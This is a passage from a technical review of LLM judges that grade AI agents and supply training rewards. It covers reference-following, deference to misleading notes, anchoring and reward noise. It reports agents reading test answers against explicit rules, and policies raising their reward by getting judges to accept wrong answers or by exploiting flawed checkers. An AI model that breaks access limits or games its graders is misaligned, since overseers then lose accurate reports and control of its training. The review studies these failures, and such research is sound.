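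Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs (kappa 0.87), but this doesn't show that either is right. They agreed much less (kappa 0.52) on one of the three tasks, where the data were random noise, so no model could legitimately do better than chance. One judge flagged 11.7% of the runs and the other 21.0%.

The agents' instructions allowed them to use the test answers only through the scoring program. Many agents read the answers anyway and used them to choose between models. But under the judges' prompt, exploiting the test set during exploration was not reward hacking unless the submitted solution reflected it, so an agent could break an explicit rule and still count as honest.

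Both definitions are defensible. What the agent did along the way matters to someone who wants to know whether it will respect limits on its access, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the final model is any good. If an annotation doesn't specify which of these its label measures, each judge or annotator has to decide.

Applying Do and colleagues' rule against unnecessary changes to the computer similarly requires interpreting the user's request. An agent that installs a missing package to run a test makes a change the user didn't mention but may well have expected. People and judges can apply the rule consistently only if they agree on what the request implies.

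### Does the annotation cause the agreement?

Judges with criteria had the highest agreement in the table, but this doesn't prove that the criteria were the reason, because the studies also used different tasks, models and types of verdict. Most of the annotators graded against the same requirements as the judge, so a wrong requirement would not lower their agreement, as with the trivia questions earlier. These figures mainly measure how well a judge applies an annotation, and much less whether the annotation identifies good runs.

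Wang, Gu and colleagues' error analysis suggests where an annotation might help. Of the 78 runs that most methods misjudged with Qwen2.5-VL, 54 were failures that the judge accepted because it overlooked a condition, such as the "nearest" car park, or counted partial completion as success. A list of criteria would draw attention to these points.

Other errors need a different remedy. With GPT-5-mini, the most common cause was relying too much on the last screenshot, which accounted for 12 of the 48 runs. Another 7 involved changes the screenshots didn't show. In those cases the judge needs access to the phone's data, because a note on the expected outcome can't show whether it happened.

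In one method that Wang, Gu and colleagues tested, a model breaks the request into necessary goals before it grades the run. This method graded 78% to 84% of runs correctly, compared with 85% to 91% for the simple prompt with the same five models. But the two methods also present the screenshots differently. The result is a reason to doubt model-written goals, but it is weak evidence about human annotations.

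The same data could support a fairer test. Of the 931 runs, 220 are on tasks from SPA-Bench, a phone benchmark that has annotations of what the screen should show after a successful run. Wang, Gu and colleagues left these annotations out of the judge's input because the other benchmarks had nothing equivalent. Their human annotators labelled the runs using only the request and the record. Grading the 220 runs twice with the same judge, once with SPA-Bench's annotations and once without, would show how much those annotations contribute.

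## Do judges of agents check an action or match it to the text they see?

An agent acts by making *tool calls*. Each call names a function and gives a value for each of its *arguments*, such as the date for a hotel search or the ID of a car to look up. Some developers have a judge check these values, sometimes before the call runs. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges work out what a value should be or mainly look for it in their input.

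In one example, a customer wants to rent a car at Perth Airport and return it at Brisbane Airport. The agent searches for cars and then requests details using the correct vehicle ID, 657356933. The ID starts at character 2,946 of the 8,560-character search result, but the judges' input contains only the first 1,000 characters. All four judges that graded this call rejected the ID.

The cut is realistic because developers often shorten old tool results to save space. For example, OpenAI's software kit for building agents includes a function that trims tool results longer than 500 characters if they came before the last two turns.

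### Where a correct value comes from

Ma and colleagues sort argument values into five groups with a program that matches text:

| Group | Source of the value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The part of the conversation and tool results that the judge sees | The user names Perth Airport, and the agent searches for "Perth Airport" |
| History-only | A part of the record that is missing from the judge's input | The vehicle ID above |
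| Format | The record, but in another form | "3 March 2026" becomes "2026-03-03" |
| Default | The function's documentation | The user doesn't mention image quality, so the agent uses the default, "high" |
| No source | Nothing that the program can match, so the agent has to infer or calculate the value | The user wants two nights from 3 March, so the check-out date is 5 March |

The *derivation gap* measures how much less often a judge accepts correct values when they are not visible:

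gap for a group = share of correct visible values accepted − share of correct values in the group accepted

The researchers tested five LLMs with 4 to 27 billion parameters and two scoring models, CLM and Jev, which return a probability instead of text. Because the judges' score ranges differ widely, the researchers set a separate pass mark for each judge, at which it accepted 80% of all correct values. The table shows, for each of three benchmarks, the group with the most notable gap.

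| Benchmark | Group | Gap across the seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| FC-RewardBench (single requests, nothing cut) | Default | 14 to 51 points |
| ComplexFuncBench (tasks with several steps and long tool results) | History-only | 56 to 81 points |
| FinTrace (financial queries) | No source | 23 to 32 points |

Larger judges did not reliably have smaller gaps. On defaults, the gap was 36 points for Qwen3.8 27B and 14 for Qwen3 8B.

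A judge should trust a group of values less if more of them are wrong. That can't explain the first two rows, because defaults were correct about as often as visible values (77% against 75%), and so were history-only values (83% against 82%). On FinTrace, however, only 45% of the values without a source were correct, compared with 97.5% of the visible ones, so some of the gap in trust there may be justified.

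### How much does missing information explain?

The vehicle ID suggests that judges reject values whose source they can't see. To test this, Ma and colleagues took 257 single requests and moved one value from each into the result of an earlier search. The search result lists eight entries, and the request now identifies the right one by a feature no other entry has. In one version, the right entry comes second, where the judge can see it. In the other, it comes last, after the point where the text shown to the judge is cut off, while a wrong entry stays visible at the top.

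All four judges had an AUROC of at least 0.92 when the right entry was visible. When that entry was hidden, AUROC fell to between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. In comparisons between only the correct value and the wrong one at the top, the judges scored the wrong value higher 60% to 73% of the time. Lack of information alone should have produced no preference for either value. The judges could even have ruled out the visible entry, because it lacks the feature named in the request.

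Three of the judges can read long inputs, and their AUROC rose to at least 0.98 when they saw the full search result. Full histories also helped with the real history-only values in ComplexFuncBench, where the gap shrank from 59 to 22 points for Jev, from 75 to 12 for Qwen3 8B, and from 57 to 3 for Qwen3.8 27B. But on values without a source, the full history did not improve AUROC for any of the three, and Qwen3 8B's fell by 0.14. The longer text contains nothing that matches those values, and it gives the judge more to search through.

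Default values are the clearest evidence that missing information isn't the whole cause, because the default is in the documentation the judge reads and nothing has been removed. In one case, a user asks for details of someone's internships without naming an organisation. The correct value for the organisation is therefore the default, "Not specified", but all four judges scored it below their pass marks.

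Adding a line that repeated the default and listed any related words in the request changed acceptance by at most 6 points. It worked much better to explain briefly that the default applied because the request named no organisation. Across all 185 correct defaults, explanations of this kind raised acceptance from 51–66% to 73–86%. The judges already had the facts, so the explanations added only the conclusion that the default was right for this request.

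A judge can also accept a wrong value because the text it sees contains that value. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that occurred somewhere in the full history and added the surrounding passages to the judge's input. Three of the judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of them each. Qwen3.8 27B accepted only 2, so a stronger judge may be better at telling whether a value is relevant or just present.

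### Changing one value in the reference

In the most direct test, Ma and colleagues changed only the reference, replacing the correct value it named with a wrong one and leaving every other word the same. On FC-RewardBench and ComplexFuncBench, the four judges' acceptance rates fell by 15 to 57 points for correct values and rose by 20 to 58 points for the wrong ones.

One user asks for an alarm at "5 in the afternoon", and the function requires 24-hour time. The original reference gives 17:00 and the altered one gives 15:00, but both quote the user's words as the source. With the altered reference, all four judges accepted 15:00 and rejected 17:00, although the request they were shown clearly meant 17:00. Qwen3.8 27B gave 17:00 a score of 0.0005 and 15:00 a score of 0.989.

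This is an extreme case, since all four judges reversed both verdicts on only 14 of the 749 arguments from these two benchmarks. AUROC with altered references ranged from 0.43 to 0.78, so some judges still scored correct values higher than incorrect ones more often than not.

In FinTrace, a program created the wrong values by changing a company's stock symbol, a date or a reporting period. Acceptance of these wrong values rose by at most 20 points, but acceptance of correct values still fell by 26 to 73 points for three of the judges. This fits the results with swapped answers to factual questions, where judges also differed mainly in whether they accepted the false answer.

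### Writing the reference without seeing the candidate

Since judges rely so heavily on a stated value, Ma and colleagues' method, DeRef, gives them one. A separate model reads the full history and the function's documentation, but not the agent's proposed value. It writes, in at most three sentences, what the value should be and where it comes from, or that the context doesn't determine it. The judge then grades the agent's value using this text and its usual shortened input.

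The table gives AUROC on ComplexFuncBench. The third column uses the method of revising the candidate (REVISEVAL), applied here to the agent's tool call.

| Judge | Shortened input | Full history | Revised call as reference | DeRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 0.634 | not tested | 0.818 | 0.856 |
| Jev | 0.750 | 0.798 | 0.872 | 0.887 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.668 | 0.669 | 0.818 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.789 | 0.855 | 0.935 | 0.951 |

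DeRef outperformed the shortened input for all four judges on all three benchmarks. The gains were smaller on the other two benchmarks, as little as 0.014 for Qwen3.8 27B on FC-RewardBench. Qwen3.8 27B also writes the references, after reasoning at length. When it judged the ComplexFuncBench values directly, with reasoning and the full history, it reached only 0.903, so settling the expected value in a separate step seems to help.

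Hiding the agent's value from the writer is meant to keep the reference from repeating the agent's mistake. On ComplexFuncBench, references gave 1.1% of the agent's wrong values as the expected ones when the writer couldn't see them, and 6.6% when it could. Revised calls kept the wrong value in 17% of cases. But hiding the value did not always improve the final verdicts. Averaged over the four judges, it lowered AUROC by 0.027 on ComplexFuncBench and raised it by 0.026 on FC-RewardBench.

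Each argument in these benchmarks has a single accepted value, which favours any method that states it. If the benchmark labels another correct value as wrong, a judge that follows the reference gets credit for wrongly rejecting it. Two annotators checked 100 values labelled wrong in ComplexFuncBench and confirmed that 97 were wrong. Most of DeRef's gain remained even when the researchers removed the 3% of wrong values that contributed most to it. They did not test the largest commercial models as judges, which may depend less on a stated value.

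### Would a human reference work the same way?

Models wrote all the references in these experiments. The judges' prompt did not say who wrote them, and described them only as expected values written before the proposed value was seen. A judge that follows such a reference would probably follow the same words from a person, even if they were wrong. This is an inference, because Ma and colleagues did not test human references.

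The gains from DeRef may carry over less well to human references. DeRef's references each describe one step of one run and are written after the model has read what the tools returned. People usually annotate a task before any agent attempts it, so they can write that the alarm should be set for 17:00 but may have no way to know which vehicle ID a later search will return. A human reference could instead give a rule, such as "the ID of the cheapest car in the results", but the judge would then need the results to apply it.

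*EVIDENT* (2026) uses human-written evidence checks to grade agents that operate apps and websites. The judge lists what the screenshots show, such as prices, dates and selected filters, before deciding whether the agent succeeded. It then compares the agent's answer and the human checks with that list. The agent's own thoughts count as evidence only if the same information appears on the screen, so an agent gets no credit just for writing "I have applied the filter." This order should make it harder for a judge to find support for an answer just because someone has stated it, but the judge is still limited to what the screenshots show.

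### Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge with tools can itself open the saved file or query the database. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the same judge models with and without such tools on 516 labelled trajectories from 155 tasks. For tasks on files, databases and office software, they rebuilt the environment as the agent had left it. The table gives F1 in percent.

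| Tasks | GPT-5-mini: no tools | GPT-5-mini: tools | DeepSeek V3.2: no tools | DeepSeek V3.2: tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| All seven types of task | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised the overall score by about 13 points for both models. The file and database sets contain roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so a judge that accepted every run would have an F1 of about 67. GPT-5-mini with tools scored barely above that on both sets. Tool access also doesn't fully replace a stronger model, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5-mini with them.

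One reason is that the judge has to decide what to look at. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that requires notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of all the slides, and the program that inspects the computer for it kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The paper's own judge requested a slide without notes, and one such slide was enough to fail the run.

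Wang and colleagues trained this judge to give the same verdicts as a program that checks the outcome. The comparison below uses the same 4-billion-parameter model throughout, with results averaged over desktop, phone and web tasks.

| Judge | Agreement with the outcome check |
|---|---|
| Sees only the recorded screenshots (three methods) | 62.5% to 65.2% |
| Can inspect the environment, prompted only | 69.6% |
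| Can inspect the environment, trained | 74.1% |

With prompting alone, GPT-5.4 averaged 68.1%, no better than the small model. On desktop tasks, however, it agreed with the outcome check 81.9% of the time, nearly the same as the trained judge's 82.0%, so the trained judge's advantage came from phone and web tasks.

Inspecting the environment doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) presents a judge that starts with the final screenshot, looks at earlier ones if needed, and probes the live system only when the screenshots aren't enough to decide. In Wang and colleagues' test with the small model, this method scored 64.0%, slightly below the best method that used only screenshots.

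In a different setting, where judges choose the better of two written responses, You et al. found no consistent advantage for judges that used tools or several cooperating models. On one of their three benchmarks, only one of five such judges clearly beat models that simply reasoned before answering. These benchmarks are a weak test of evidence gathering, since in many pairs the judge has little to look up.

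### Following a note despite the evidence

Evidence helps only if the judge acts on it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges full access to the environment and one misleading sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run. According to the sentence, the expert had confidently concluded either that the agent met every requirement or that it left some unmet. The sentence always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it. Unlike a reference, it gave a verdict on the candidate without describing a good result.

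In the worst combination of judge and dataset, the note overturned 40% of the correct verdicts. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, both with and without the note, but with the note it marked the run as failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, a panel of models attributed 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals to this pattern, in which the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the note.

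The wording of a claim and its supposed author both affected the verdicts. A casual remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run still reversed about one correct verdict in ten. In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6, a claim attributed to a domain expert had more influence than the same claim attributed to an earlier LLM judge. If that applies to references too, judges may follow a human expert's note more closely than a model's, whether or not the note is right.

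The note overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, but only 5% when the model was told not to defer to earlier reviews. When the judge had been wrong, the note always pointed to the right verdict, and the instruction reduced the share of these errors that were corrected from 30% to 12%. Such a warning therefore makes sense when the notes are often wrong, but does harm when they are usually better than the judge.

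An earlier score can influence a judge even if that score contains no information about the candidate. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average in this condition. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but less than 0.1 for two of the seven.

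The judges weren't told that the score was random, and a real low score would be some evidence of a weak text. The attempt number may also have contributed. Still, a developer who asks for a second grade usually wants an independent one.

Wrong labels had a similar effect on messages that people had already classified for compliance with a company's rules. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label for 219 of these messages. The model had classified 167 of the 219 correctly without the label, but it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those. A warning to ignore earlier results prevented the loss of accuracy on these messages, but it did not reduce the drop in scores when the researchers tried it on one of the 20 texts. The simplest protection is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt, which loses no useful information when they have no bearing on the candidate.

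## When does a judge with references make a useful training reward?

In an evaluation, a wrong verdict gives one candidate the wrong grade. In training, it also makes the model being trained, called the *policy*, more or less likely to produce similar candidates. A judge is a useful reward if the policy gets better at the task as training raises the score the judge gives it. A judge can meet this condition despite many mistakes or fail it with only a few, because some kinds of mistake do far more harm than others.

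### From a verdict to a reward

In online reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge grades them, and training makes the better-graded answers more likely. The updated policy then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

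If the judge passes two of eight answers, those two each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get an advantage of −0.58. If it passes or fails all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the reward comes from comparing an answer with a known solution or running tests on a program.

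Preference tuning works with pairs of answers instead. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a judge picks a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ to the same prompt, and training lowers this loss:

loss = −log logistic(β × [log(π(y⁺) ÷ π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) ÷ π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before DPO began, and β controls how far the policy may move from its starting point. Developers often collect all the pairs before training, so the judge never grades what the policy writes later. The policy therefore has fewer chances to exploit the judge's mistakes than in online training, unless developers repeat the procedure with new answers.

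### Errors at the same rate everywhere

Let p be the policy's true success rate, a the share of good answers that the judge rejects, and b the share of bad answers that it accepts. If a and b are the same for all policies and items, then

expected reward = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p

With a = 20% and b = 10%, a policy that succeeds half the time gets an average reward of 0.45, and one that succeeds 60% of the time gets 0.52. The 10-point gap in success rate shrinks to a 7-point gap in reward, but the better policy still gets more, as it does whenever a + b is below 1. When a + b is exactly 1, all policies get the same average reward, and above 1, worse policies get more.

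The factor 1 − a − b, known as Youden's J, equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy, minus 1. If the errors in Kumar and colleagues' test on news summaries were uniform, giving the judge the reference as well as the article would lower J from 0.54 to 0.24 and more than halve the difference in reward between a good policy and a bad one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what uniform errors do under GRPO. In their simplest model, the success rate changes at a speed proportional to

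(J ÷ s) × p² × (1 − p)²

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as J is positive and the policy sometimes succeeds, its success rate eventually approaches 100%, and the errors only slow it down. A negative J drives it towards zero. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python programs, and learning did reverse where J changed sign.

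Real training runs have a limited length, so slower learning can also mean a worse final model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports the scores from the Python experiment. The model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

The formula suggests why false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. When a policy succeeds only 10% of the time, a judge with a = 60% and b = 10% passes 13% of its answers, so s is 0.34. Swapping the two error rates gives a judge that passes 63% of answers, so s is 0.48. J is the same for both judges, but the policy learns about 30% more slowly with the second.

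Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30% reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning.

Good results with a noisy reward don't always come from the reward. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the same test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One possibility is that the model had already seen the test questions. This matters because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

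### Why errors from references are different

Errors caused by a reference depend on the item. Suppose the reference answer to a mathematics question is wrong, and the policy writes eight answers: five that are correct, two that repeat the reference's mistake, and one with a different error. A judge that follows the reference passes only the two that repeat the mistake, so GRPO makes that mistake more likely. If no answer repeats it, the judge fails all eight and the policy learns nothing from the question. Wrong references should therefore do the most harm when they contain mistakes the policy already tends to make.

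Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced correct references with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points across five mathematics benchmarks when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all were. A small share of wrong references may therefore do little harm, at least in mathematics. A correction that adjusts training for a known rate of uniform errors did not help here, even when the researchers used the true error rates.

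Errors also depend on how closely an answer resembles the reference. Suppose policy A writes in its own way, while policy B imitates the references' wording and format:

| Policy | True success rate | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 5% | 0.505 |
| B | 60% | 5% | 15% | 0.630 |

For each policy, the judge's two error rates add up to far less than 1, but the worse policy, B, gets a higher reward. Training can then raise the reward by moving the policy from A towards B. Testing the judge on a mixture of both policies' answers would give a good J and would not reveal the problem.

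Controlled experiments confirm that an average error rate can be misleading. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models on simple tasks using checkers designed to make specific mistakes, and found that neither the overall error rate nor J predicted the outcome well. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a model trained with a correct checker solved 85.6% of the tasks. When the checker also accepted any answer containing "python", the model ended at 0.6%. When it also accepted answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. False rejections also affect what a model writes. A model trained with a checker that rejected answers in English learned to answer in Chinese.

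Naturally occurring mistakes can have milder effects. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied code training with weak tests, which are a kind of human reference. In all three model families, the share of reward that came from false acceptances stayed flat or shrank during training. But close to half of the reward for programs that should have failed went to programs with real bugs. These were concentrated on certain tasks, so a good average hid the tasks where the tests were rewarding buggy code.

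A judge's accuracy before training is only a rough guide to how useful it will be as a training reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. In another case, a checker far more accurate than a standard one improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

### Preference tuning with references

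Shi and colleagues had improved weak judges' accuracy with a prompt for using references, and they tested whether the same prompt would also help in training. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote references for 60,000 instructions at a cost of about $40.

In training, each model first learned to imitate the references. It then wrote five answers to each instruction and judged all ten possible pairs itself. The best and worst answers became a pair for DPO. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

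| Training | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| … with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| … with the model as judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| … with the model as judge, reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
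| … with a separately trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Giving the judge the reference raised scores by an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. The judge with references worked about as well as ArmoRM, a reward model that required preference data for training. Qwen's 2.3-point improvement on Arena-Hard is within the reported margin of error.

Imitating the references provided most of their benefit, adding 29 and 34 points on AlpacaEval. Including the references in the judge's prompt as well added another 5 or 6 points. Someone who already has good references should try imitation first.

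With weaker references from GPT-4o-mini, the reference-guided judge raised scores by only 1.8 points over the reference-free one on AlpacaEval but by 16.6 on Arena-Hard. It's hard to see why weaker references would help so much more on one benchmark, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful. All the scores also come from GPT-4-family judges, and people might not share those judges' preference for the new answers. Since the method was DPO with pairs collected in advance, the results don't show how reliable the same judge would be in online training.

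### What happens without a reference

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K school mathematics. Each model judged its own answers without a reference. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones for DPO and ran the procedure twice, with new answers each time. Zhou tracked true accuracy separately by comparing the models' answers with the correct ones, which neither the judge nor the training used.

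Training raised the judge's pass rate for the 4-billion-parameter model from 72% to 94%, but true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Before training, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and had a J of 0.31. With these values, the formula for uniform errors gives an expected reward of 0.651 + 0.313 × 0.209 = 0.716, which matches the measured pass rate, and it predicts that more reward should mean more correct answers. But after training, J had fallen to 0.06, and the policy had gained reward by raising the share of wrong answers the judge accepted (b) to 91%, rather than by raising its own accuracy (p).

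When Zhou replaced the judge with a comparison against the correct reference answer and changed nothing else, the inflation disappeared, although accuracy rose by only 3 points. Switching to other judges helped much less. Judges from two other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, and a panel of three judges that had to agree still accepted 55% of them.

Zhou deliberately made the experiment hard for the judge by having the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The pass rate can exceed true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so a policy that is usually right can gain little reward by fooling the judge. When the policy could reason first and started at 84% accuracy, the pass rate exceeded true accuracy by only 9 points after training.

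A judge can also supply its own reference if it can solve the problem. When Zhou required the judge to commit to an answer before using the candidate answer, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. It accepted 72% when a prompt only told it to recompute the answer. Using the first method as the training reward prevented the inflation. The method wouldn't help on questions the judge can't answer, where self-written references failed in Krumdick and colleagues' tests.

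Zhou could see the failure only because of the separate check. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that this limit is general when a judge accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. The judge returns the same verdicts whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so the answers, rewards and updates look the same too. No program that studies only this record can tell whether the judge has accepted wrong answers.

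A rising reward can then hide a decline in correct answers. If the judge accepts 60% of answers and 10% of those are wrong, 54% of all answers are both accepted and correct. If acceptance rises to 80% but 40% of the accepted answers are wrong, that share falls to 48%. Moya and colleagues add *audits*, which establish whether some of the accepted answers are correct, and use the results to adjust training. In simulations and with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and raised correctness. A judge with references also needs audits because, although references bring outside information into the reward, their own mistakes can't be detected from the training record.

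### Revising on the judge's advice

A judge can also steer a model without training. Kumar and colleagues had a judge report faults in a model's answers, let the model revise each answer once, and checked the result with a program. The first column below covers 1,080 responses to instructions with checkable constraints, such as a length limit or a required keyword.

| Feedback | Constraints satisfied | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
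|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the instruction, source facts or problem | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with them | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| "Revise", with no report | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report based on the program's check | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The judge in the second row saw only the response when it checked constraints. Its reports led the model to fix 90 constraints and break 331. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of those 331 as violated. In a more realistic case, where the judge also saw the user's request with the constraints removed, the share of constraints satisfied still fell by 8 points on a sample of 300 responses.

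For factual answers and arithmetic, the report in the last row indicated only whether the answer was wrong according to the answer key. This minimal use of a correct reference still raised accuracy by 3 or 4 points. Giving a judge the missing material helped less reliably. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in the table, barely helped on facts and slightly lowered arithmetic scores, while Claude Haiku 4.5 improved both. These experiments never changed the model's weights, so they show that bad feedback can make a system perform worse, but not what training on that feedback would do.

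### Rewards calculated from a reference

A program can compute a reward from a reference without an LLM judge. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU for this in *BLEUBERI*, although BLEU is weak on single sentences. They first tested it on 889 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared. BLEU with five model-written references agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer and about 77% for two reward models. Agreement fell to 60.9% with a single reference from a very weak model, so the references had to be good.

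They then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, where the model's first answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The prompts came from a pool in which people had written 45% of the references. The table gives average scores over four automatic benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation of the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
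| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU did much better than random rewards, so Qwen's tendency to improve under almost any reward can't explain the result. BLEU also came close to the reward model, though imitation was slightly better for Llama. Chang and colleagues also had the trained models' answers compared by people, who rated the BLEU-trained models about as highly as those trained with the reward model. These ratings support the benchmark results, while Shi and colleagues' main results lack such support from human judgment.

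BLEU can succeed here because GRPO only needs it to put answers to the same prompt in roughly the right order. In Chang and colleagues' example, a prompt asks for the world population in 2000 in two languages, and the better response shares the figure 6.1 billion and the language headings with the reference. Training also made only one pass over the prompts, which left the policy little time to learn to copy wording for its own sake. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the similar metric ROUGE added only 2 or 3 points on AlpacaEval, perhaps because the models had already learned to imitate the references, so their answers differed less in how closely they matched the references.

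In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), an LLM extracts checkable points of content and style from a reference response before training, and simple rules then score each new answer on them. The paper argues that this greatly reduces reward hacking, because an answer can't get a good score through persuasion. But, as with BLEU, an answer can still score well by using the expected phrases even if its meaning is wrong.

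*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own weighted criteria. Comparing a response with one correct answer is the special case of a single criterion. Separate criteria allow partial credit, but the weights matter. In the earlier example of the sales sheet for Priya, equal weights for the right week, the PDF format and the right recipient would give an agent two thirds of the reward for sending Priya a PDF of the wrong week.

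References can improve the criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when reference answers guided the criteria, and 32.0 when they did not. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this approach, describes work that used known answers for closed questions and criteria for open ones, and got better results than with either alone.

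### Training agents with a tested judge

Agent developers have started to test their judges against human labels before using them as rewards. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that had no references on 296 phone runs labelled by people. Its verdicts matched the labels on 90% of the English runs and 89% of the Chinese ones. They then used the judge to train an agent on eight phone tasks, and the success rate rose. But no program could check these tasks, so the reported rise presumably rests on the judge's own verdicts. The labelled runs also came from before training, so they don't show how accurate the judge was on the trained agent's runs.

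*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small agent to find and use software tools. An LLM judge sees the task, the tool results and the final answer, but no reference. It decides whether the answer is complete, whether the tool results support the answer's claims, and whether those results were sufficient for the task. The agent earns the full reward only if all three verdicts are positive. For a separate part of the reward, a program counts how many of the tools in a reference solution the agent found and successfully called, matching them by name only.

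The judge's three verdicts were right on 89%, 83% and 81% of 100 runs labelled by people. All three were right on between 53% and 81% of the runs, depending on how the errors overlap. The paper doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections, so we can't calculate J.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's completion rate on ToolBench from 31.9% after imitation training to 49.7%, but another LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decided which tasks were complete. On API-Bank, where a program compares the agent's calls with the correct ones, success rose from 20% to 24%, or two more tasks out of 50. The share of correct calls rose more convincingly, from 43.5% to 58.0%.

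The way the rewards were combined also mattered. Yue and colleagues normalised each part of the reward separately before adding them. When they added the parts before normalising, the agent still reached 47.0% on ToolBench, but its success on API-Bank fell to 14%, below its level before reinforcement learning. This agent was better than the final one at calling the reference tools on ToolBench, yet completed fewer tasks. They did not train a version without the reward for reference tools, so that reward's contribution to the final agent is unknown.

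## How does training exploit the errors of a judge with references?

A policy can exploit a judge's mistakes without planning to. If it sometimes produces a bad output that the judge accepts, training makes such outputs more common.

### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the order-cancellation item from the first section, where the annotation is to ask before cancelling. In three attempts it asks first (A), in three it checks the history and cancels the only open order (B), and in two it cancels the delivered order before asking (C).

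A judge that matches the annotation's wording passes A and C, so five runs earn a reward of 1 and three earn 0. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484. The table compares the GRPO advantages under this judge with those under a judge that checks the order records.

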